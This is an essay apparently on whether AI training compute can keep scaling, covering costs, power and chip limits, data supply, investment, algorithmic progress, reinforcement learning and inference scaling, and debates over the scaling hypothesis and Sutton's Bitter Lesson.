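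An earlier estimate, which applied the method of Cottier and colleagues to 45 models in Epoch AI's data, put cost growth at 2.4-fold a year. Starting from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, a training run would cost about $0.9 billion by September 2026 at that rate, and $3.2 billion at the later estimate's faster rate.

As of July 2026, the largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 600 times MT-NLG's compute.

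Training compute has not grown smoothly at every company. Earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead it used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to market pressure, because a larger run would have taken longer, and predicts that the next flagship will use more compute than GPT-4.5.

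That prediction seems to have been correct. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans for 400,000, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). (The article speaks of 100,000 server *racks* in one place, but at 72 GPUs per rack that would be over seven million GPUs.)

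A search found no public estimate of the total compute for Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026 (a leading model whose developer keeps such details private). As a rough guess, if 100,000 GPUs each did 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak for that generation, 100 days of training would total 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a thousand times MT-NLG's compute but less than twice that of Grok 4, which came more than a year before Astra. Because the speed and duration are assumed, this is only weak evidence that the largest runs have recently grown more slowly than fivefold a year.

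The growth of AI supercomputers is better documented. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months, in data covering perhaps 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* lists the largest as having a power capacity of 13 megawatts in 2019 and 280 in 2025. Epoch AI has since tracked individual data centres using satellite images and building permits. The table shows some of the record-holders from its June 2026 list, with the last two rows from *Trends in AI*. The unit is the H100, NVIDIA's successor to the A100, which is about three times as fast as the A100.

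| Date | Data centre | Computing power, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3,700,000 |

Selene, the supercomputer that trained MT-NLG, was equivalent to about 1,400 H100s. Colossus 2 has about a thousand times as much computing power. If it could train a model of MT-NLG's size as efficiently as Selene did, the whole run would take about half an hour. New Carlisle cost $35 billion, roughly 300 times what all of Selene's servers would have cost at the price Simon used.

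Companies use only part of this capacity to train any one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. In 2025, about half of its compute went to serving users and the rest to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

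### Electricity, chips and time

In Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, the rate they measured at the time. Six more years of that growth would take the largest training run from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They estimated the largest run that each resource would allow by 2030.

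| Limit | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in communication and computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, limited first by electricity and then by chips. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would have to grow only about threefold a year to reach that size by the end of 2030.

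Their electricity estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs 5,000 times as much computation. But they expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. A later study by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expects the largest runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 gigawatts.

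A demand of 6 gigawatts is only about 1% of the 477 gigawatts that the United States generated on average in 2023, but it is enormous for one site, since even aluminium smelters rarely use much more than 1 gigawatt. Time is a bigger problem than money. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that building power plants would add about 40% to the cost of the GPUs by 2030. A gas plant takes under two years to build, but a transmission line takes about ten, and new plants were waiting five years for a grid connection. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating their own power, as xAI did with mobile generators at Colossus 1, or by training one model at several sites.

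So far construction has kept up. The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the largest now have a capacity of about a gigawatt. At that rate, the record would reach 6 gigawatts around the start of 2029.

In 2024 the chip shortage came from limited capacity for packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and from a limited supply of the fast memory itself, which was nearly sold out until 2026. Making the processors was less of a problem, since NVIDIA's H100s used only about 5% of the suitable capacity at their manufacturer, TSMC. Sevilla and colleagues expected GPU production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Their central estimate was that the chips available for training in 2030 would have the computing power of 100 million H100s.

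Production has been towards the upper end of that range. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each chip improves by 44% a year, as the 2024 study assumed, the number of chips has grown by about 70% a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, which is more computing power than the largest data centre has.

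But 2.5-fold annual growth in supply can't support fivefold growth in the largest training run for long, because the run's share of the world's chips would have to double every year. That share has some room to grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, and their final runs took only part of that. If a run started at 5% of the world's chips and its share doubled every year, it would need 80% after four years. Long before then, it would take chips from experiments and paying customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for generated tokens was already growing much faster than supply. Unless chip production speeds up, the growth of the largest runs will probably slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

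Longer training runs can't sustain the growth in training compute indefinitely. Epoch AI attributes about a third of that growth since 2018 to longer training. It estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If the trend continues, leading runs will reach that length around 2027.

The delays in the table's last row arise because a training program has to process layers and batches in order, and larger batches help only up to a point. Coordination between processors does limit scaling, as Lohn and Musser said, but by this estimate the limit is well above the scale possible in 2030.

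### Whether there is enough text

In 2021 few people worried about running out of text. One forum reader wrote that public collections already held more than anyone would need for the foreseeable future, a reasonable view before the Chinchilla result. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs a model with about 41 trillion parameters and a dataset of about 820 trillion tokens.

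Sevilla and colleagues estimate that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of text, excluding duplicates. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for text that others have already collected, or as high as 3,000 trillion with private data included. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. Training on the whole web would mean using roughly 30 times as much text and a model 30 times as large, which would take 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With compute growing fourfold a year, training runs in 2024 were about five years from reaching that size.

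Developers can train on the same text more than once, as MT-NLG's developers did with Wikipedia. They can also add images and video, each of which might supply about as many tokens as text does. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate how these options could add up to their highest estimate. They start with 2 quadrillion tokens of text, from a high estimate by Villalobos and others, and 4 quadrillion from images and video. They assume that this total doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80% of it, and that a model trains on the remainder ten times. The result is a little over 20 quadrillion tokens. Several of these assumptions are generous, since a model must eventually learn less from repeated text than from new text, and nobody knows how much training on video improves a model's reasoning.

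*Synthetic* data, which one model generates to train another, might remove the limit. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. For example, a model can write many solutions to a programming problem, and a computer can keep only those that pass the tests.

Sevilla and colleagues argue that using synthetic data would roughly double the compute needed to train a model. Suppose that a new model with N parameters is trained on D tokens, using ten times the compute used to train the model that generates its data. The generator then has N/√10 parameters, since parameters grow with the square root of compute. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter. If the generator reasons step by step, it uses about ten times as many operations, and its answers become about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating D tokens therefore takes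 2 × 10 × (N/√10) × D, or about 6.3 × N × D, operations, almost the same as the 6 × N × D needed to train the new model.

Nobody had demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model's pretraining when they wrote, so they left synthetic data out of their estimates. The argument is weakest for subjects where answers can't be checked reliably, because the generator's mistakes then become training data. A developer could run short of useful text about history or law while having unlimited mathematics problems. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make scaling more expensive and push it towards tasks that a computer can mark than to stop it.

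### Whether anyone will pay

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by only about a third, so spending must keep multiplying for progress to stay steady. The table starts with MT-NLG's $4 million training run and assumes that compute grows fivefold a year. The last column also assumes that the compute a dollar buys grows by 49% a year.

| Compute | Years | Remaining reducible loss | Cost at fixed prices | Cost with cheaper chips |
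|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0 | 100% | $4 million | $4 million |
| 10× | 1.4 | 67% | $40 million | $23 million |
| 100× | 2.9 | 44% | $400 million | $130 million |
| 1,000× | 4.3 | 30% | $4 billion | $720 million |
| 10,000× | 5.7 | 20% | $40 billion | $4.1 billion |

Cheaper chips cut the cost of the last run to about a tenth, but reducing the loss still gets more expensive as models scale. The first step removes 33 percentage points of the reducible loss for an extra $19 million, while the last removes 10 points for an extra $3.4 billion, nearly 600 times as much per point. Better algorithms reduce these costs further.

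The usual reply is that customers pay for what a model can do, and its usefulness can rise much faster than its loss falls. So far this has been enough to sustain funding. Leading AI companies' combined revenue grew more than ninefold in 2023–2024, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. A $3 billion training run would be about 6% of that.

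Revenue has not covered the whole expansion. Spending on AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, or around $430 billion a year, twice its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors. In an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI still judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but how much investors provide depends on their expectations as well as on sales.

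Sevilla and colleagues point out that the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so an AI system that could replace much of that work would justify an investment of trillions. But this makes the fourth premise depend partly on the strong conclusion, because investors will pay for the largest runs if they expect general AI or something close to it. If they stop expecting it, scaling may end before anyone finds out whether it would have led there.

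Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from 2025, still found that every major trend could continue to 2030. It listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. The 2025 supercomputer study projected that the leading machine of June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?*, NASA's budget at the peak of the Apollo programme was 0.8% of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. That amount is little more than half of Lohn and Musser's figure, and less than the United States already spends on AI infrastructure.

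Lohn and Musser's argument still applies, but with later dates. If the largest run cost between $0.9 billion and $3.2 billion in September 2026 and costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, by 2034 or 2035 a single run would cost as much as the US economy produces in a year. Spending growth therefore has to slow well before then. Because it has driven most of the growth in compute, the largest runs will also grow more slowly unless chips start improving much faster.

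## How much of the progress since 2021 came from scale

If the largest training runs grow more slowly, the effect on progress depends on how much of the past progress came from scale. The optimists of 2021 expected better models because developers would keep adding parameters, text and compute to pretraining. The models did get much better, but that doesn't show that the optimists were right about the cause. Developers have also improved their data and algorithms, trained models further with reinforcement learning, and let them use more inference compute on each answer.

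Up to GPT-4, the record fits the 2021 argument well. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 23 times as much compute as MT-NLG and released it seventeen months after MT-NLG's announcement. After that, the training compute of the best-scoring models grew much more slowly, but their scores kept rising.

### Disappointing large models

In November 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were seeing diminishing returns from costly new models. OpenAI's next model, known internally as Orion, improved less on existing systems than GPT-4 had on its predecessor, according to MacRumors' *AI Companies Reportedly Struggling to Improve Latest Models* (2024). The full report, which NDTV reprinted as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, added that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus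 was late. Two people blamed Orion's weakness at programming partly on a shortage of code to train on.

Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. But Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and the companies' expectations were private, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had performed worse than a scaling forecast or just worse than people had hoped.

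OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model yet and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it performed as expected for the next order of magnitude and was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*.

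An outside comparison supports Chen, who had a product to sell. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, which left little time for its methods to improve. The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used these models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its scores were on the trend or slightly above it.

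A second dataset leads to the same answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but different units.

| Model | Capability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o1, high setting | 2.28 |
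| o3, high setting | 2.51 |
| GPT-5, high setting | 2.65 |

They model capability as

capability = k × ln(F) + b,

where F is the training compute, k is the return on compute, and b reflects the quality of the data and algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta trained each generation by one method. The average was 0.168. Ten times the compute should therefore add 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39. GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 more than GPT-4, so the scaling trend had not broken.

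That result is less impressive than it sounds, because OpenAI could also draw on two more years of improvements in data and algorithms. If these had helped much, GPT-4.5 should have been well above a trend based on compute alone. Either GPT-4.5 benefited little from them or the extra compute improved it less than usual.

GPT-4.5's bigger problem was that other models did as well for less money. OpenAI's o1, released two months earlier, scored higher. Transformer quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". *GPT 4.5* lists the model's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, respectively 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o.

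OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, partly because of market pressure. Epoch AI also points to advances in *post-training*, the stages after pretraining, which include reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then allowed them to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, though the figure varies between benchmarks. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

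By our estimate, little of the progress in this period came from extra training compute. Epoch AI estimates that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Tripling the compute adds 0.168 × ln(3), or 0.18, to the capability score. o3 scored 0.91 more than GPT-4, so extra training compute explains at most about a fifth of the gain. Using the highest k from the three Llama generations instead of 0.168 raises that limit to just under a quarter.

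### Better data and algorithms

Researchers measure progress in data and algorithms by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calculates from such comparisons that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

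Ho and colleagues get a similar but very uncertain result. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match that yearly gain through compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). This figure ranges from 1 to 50 across the three Llama generations. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. A lower k means that extra compute adds less capability, so better methods must explain more of the progress. The implied yearly gain in efficiency runs from fourfold for the generation with the highest k to twentyfold for the one with the lowest.

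By the same estimates, leading models gained about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that 0.3 units of that, a little over half, would have happened with no growth in compute. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that some of the apparent improvement in algorithms comes from better data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages, while the Chinese model Qwen3 learned from huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. On this view, part of the measured progress comes from choosing training text that teaches the skills people test.

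*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) tested the idea by combining training methods published between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from the same years. Patel and Han trained small models on these combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12 times the compute, while replacing the 2019 method with the 2025 method was equivalent to only 3.7 times. The two gains overlap. Their product is 44, but the yearly rate that Patel and Han report for both changes together amounts to only about 15 times over six years.

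Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of MT-NLG's compute. They warn that careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too. Some changes in method were also meant to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that a small experiment can't show. Most of their collections were drawn from the same web archive, so developers can't repeat this improvement indefinitely.

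### Improvements that need scale

All these calculations treat better methods and more compute as separate causes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that the two are often not separate. They set out to explain an estimate by Ho and others, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

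They trained small models with and without various improvements, most of which saved less than half the compute. They then compared *transformers*, the type of network behind GPT-3, MT-NLG and most later language models, with *LSTMs*, an older type that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale.

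Extended to a typical compute budget for 2023, the curves give these gains:

| Change | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| From the 2020 split between parameters and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| Other changes | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both produce much smaller gains in small models. A researcher who never had more than 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen perhaps a 20-fold improvement in all. The rest of the improvement required both the invention of the transformer and the growth in compute, so we can't credit it to either alone.

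The transformer, however, dates from 2017, so it wasn't new in 2021. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that, by 2023, algorithms had brought at most about a tenfold gain (3.7 × 2.6) over a model like MT-NLG. The researchers didn't test better data, and they left out reinforcement learning.

The 352-fold figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the large-scale figures are a very long extrapolation. The 2020 scaling laws also went wrong through extrapolation. A forum post, *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, adds that the study measures loss on ordinary text, so it may miss how better data improves performance on tasks.

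*Distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, makes it even harder to separate scale from method. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so counting only the small model's compute exaggerates the gain in efficiency. Allowing for all this, Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

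### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning builds on a model's own successful attempts, so the model can discover methods that nobody wrote down. But it learns slowly, because it may get only one score for an answer of ten thousand tokens, whereas pretraining corrects it at every token.

Scores under this kind of training follow a different curve from the loss in pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the share of problems solved, R, with

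R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their best method had a B of about 2. With that value, a model gets 10% of the possible gain at a third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Most of the improvement therefore comes within a tenfold range of compute, and further spending brings very little.

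Researchers tested the formula on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the score at 100,000. The ceiling on the score depended on the method. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%.

Model size also mattered. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This is some of the best evidence that pretraining scale still matters, because a stronger pretrained model gains more from later training. But the two models also differed in design and data, so size may not explain the whole difference.

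*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts over a doubling of compute were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A doubling is a short range compared with pretraining, where developers extrapolate over thousandfold or larger increases. The paper also found that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. The two give very different forecasts for much larger amounts of compute, because only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling.

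The best-known evidence from a commercial model comes from two charts OpenAI published with o1 in 2024. One plots accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against reinforcement-learning compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), worked out that each chart spans a roughly 100-fold increase in compute. Over that range, inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute.

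Ord combined this with estimates of how inference compares with pretraining. Each numbered GPT model used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before, and he calculated that matching that step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Developers still got large gains from little added compute because they started with so little reinforcement learning. The table shows how each tenfold increase changes the total.

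| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5× |

A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025. Ord expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase for the other leading companies.

The rate of exchange is the weak point of Ord's argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, notes that he read slopes from a few points on unnumbered axes. More importantly, it objects that better algorithms can make the curve much steeper. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, one method improved more than twice as fast as another, so later models may learn much more efficiently than o1 did. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 holds that tripling post-training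 compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's figures, tripling reinforcement learning compute is only as useful as increasing pretraining compute by a factor of about 1.4. The companies don't publish the data that would settle this.

### Longer answers

A reasoning model can use a longer answer to break a problem into steps and correct its mistakes. But each extra token requires another pass through the model, so an answer with 30 times as many tokens takes about 30 times as much computation. Each doubling of the number of tokens tends to raise accuracy by the same amount, until accuracy approaches a limit.

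In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord estimated how much of the improvement comes from longer answers alone. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed it was built from. He plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers and read off what it would score with answers as short as the older model's. Any lead at equal length comes from the newer model's training, and he attributed the rest to longer answers.

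| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares come from one pair of models and a guess about how they are related. They also understate the effect of the training, since the newer model learned to make good use of long answers through reinforcement learning. The result matters most for cost, because a company pays for training once but for long answers every time someone uses the model.

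That cost falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do the same, at about a third of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would be reversed in about two years or less. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the hardest tasks a new model can do will often need long and expensive answers at first.

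### Two readings of the record

Scaling may have continued over this period but expanded beyond pretraining. Chen told Big Technology that OpenAI could now scale along two axes, pretraining and reasoning. Reinforcement learning and long answers both turn compute into ability, and neither would work well without a strong pretrained model. GPT-6 Astra's record training run also fits this reading, since Epoch AI had expected developers to return to bigger runs once they had used up the gains that post-training offered for little compute. But reinforcement learning may account for much of the run's size, so the record doesn't prove that pretraining grew.

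The other reading, that the forecast would have failed without new ideas, fits the details better. GPT-4.5 was the closest test of the 2021 recipe at a new scale, and it improved about as much as compute alone would predict, at a price few customers would pay. The o3 calculation suggests that most of the progress after GPT-4 had causes other than scale. "New axes" is a fair description of what happened, but only in hindsight, because nobody in 2021 could have extended a curve for reasoning models when the methods behind them didn't exist.

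The ideas weren't a complete surprise, however. Brown and colleagues had recommended reinforcement learning in the GPT-3 paper because they expected pure text prediction to reach its limits, and their forecast was better than those extrapolated from the model's parameter count.

If developers have only shifted where they spend compute, progress should still follow total compute and slow when its growth slows. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that compute growth would slow by around 2029 and affect AI progress some time later. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress would slow as well, because its largest gains appear only at large scale.

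If new ideas caused most of the improvement, progress should be less regular, with modest gains between breakthroughs whose timing is unpredictable. It could stall while compute is still growing, or continue after compute levels off. Taken at face value, Ho and colleagues' range implies that if compute stopped growing, capability would still rise at between a fifth and nine-tenths of its recent rate.

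## Whether general AI needs something that scale does not supply

The fifth premise is that more scale would supply everything general AI needs. Its defenders cite what good prediction requires and how often models have surprised people. Its critics point to particular things that models can't do, and each of these objections depends on what would count as doing the thing in question.

### The scaling hypothesis

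In 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, the independent writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a model that predicts text well enough has to reason. He followed an imaginary model through training and gave rough figures for its loss in bits per character, a unit that uses base-2 logarithms and counts characters instead of tokens.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
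|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing, so every possible byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and where spaces fall |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a person who is guessing the next letter |

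The later improvements lower a model's loss only slightly but greatly affect whether its text makes sense. Any reader would notice a model picking "he" or "she" at random for a woman called Janelle, yet getting such pronouns right lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Avoiding the mistake of bringing a dead character back to life ten sentences later lowers it by even less. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, it can improve further only by getting these cases right, and that takes some grasp of causes, objects and other people's motives.

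A model might memorise instead of reasoning, but Gwern thinks that memorising stops being worthwhile when there is enough data. A table of all sums of two three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, and one for six-digit numbers has 810 billion, while the rule for addition stays about the same size. A model learns shortcuts first because they are easier, then replaces them with the general rule as it trains on more varied text. This reasoning leads to what he calls the *strong scaling hypothesis*, which holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they only have to train larger versions of it. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

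Gwern wrote that this argument alone had never convinced him. It shows that a perfect predictor of text would be intelligent, but not that training will produce one. Learning logic from text might take more text than exists. A model might use all its capacity on facts, or its design might prevent it from representing abstractions. GPT-3 changed his mind because its loss stayed on the trend and it could learn from examples in the prompt, an ability nobody had built in.

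He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits (3.3) with one in natural logarithms (1.73). GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 in natural logarithms, so the loss fell by about a quarter. This arguably helps his case, since the new abilities came from a smaller improvement in prediction than he thought.

A later experiment is harder to reconcile with Gwern's argument. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research had people compete with language models at predicting the next token of web text. Even a small version of GPT-3 did better than the people, though it could not reason nearly as well. It presumably did better on names, set phrases and formatting, which make up most of the text, and worse on the few tokens that need thought. The experiment doesn't refute Gwern's argument, which requires a model to match people on *every* string,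 but a developer can't tell from the average loss whether a model does.

### The Bitter Lesson, and its author's doubts

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, above all search and learning, because these keep improving as computing gets cheaper. In his account of the field's history, researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses far more computation does better. Chess programs beat the world champion in 1997 by searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision had similar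 histories.

Many people cite "The Bitter Lesson" in support of scaling up language models, but its examples support a weaker claim. The winning method in Go learned by playing against itself, speech recognition moved to statistical models, and vision kept the convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. Someone had to invent each of these methods before more computation could improve the results. This history gives good reason to bet on methods that scale, but little reason to think that once one such method succeeds, no others will be needed.

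Sutton doubts that language models are the right method. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether they were an instance of his lesson. He answered that they clearly use massive computation, but are also a way of putting in human knowledge. He added that systems that learn from their own experience may overtake them, as other systems overtook hand-built chess programs. He mainly objects that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen there. In his view, it has no goal in the outside world, so nothing that happens to it can show that an answer was wrong, and unexpected events don't change it.

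Patel replied that models trained with reinforcement learning do have goals, such as solving a mathematics problem, and that they had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Pretraining makes a model good enough to succeed sometimes, and the model can then learn from its successes. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting.

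Patel seems right that pretraining is a useful start, at least where someone can score the results. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a stronger pretrained model needed a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake a weaker one. Sutton's point about surprise is harder to answer. A model can change its approach partway through a problem, but what it learns doesn't carry over to later sessions unless someone trains it again.

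### Abilities that were supposed to be out of reach

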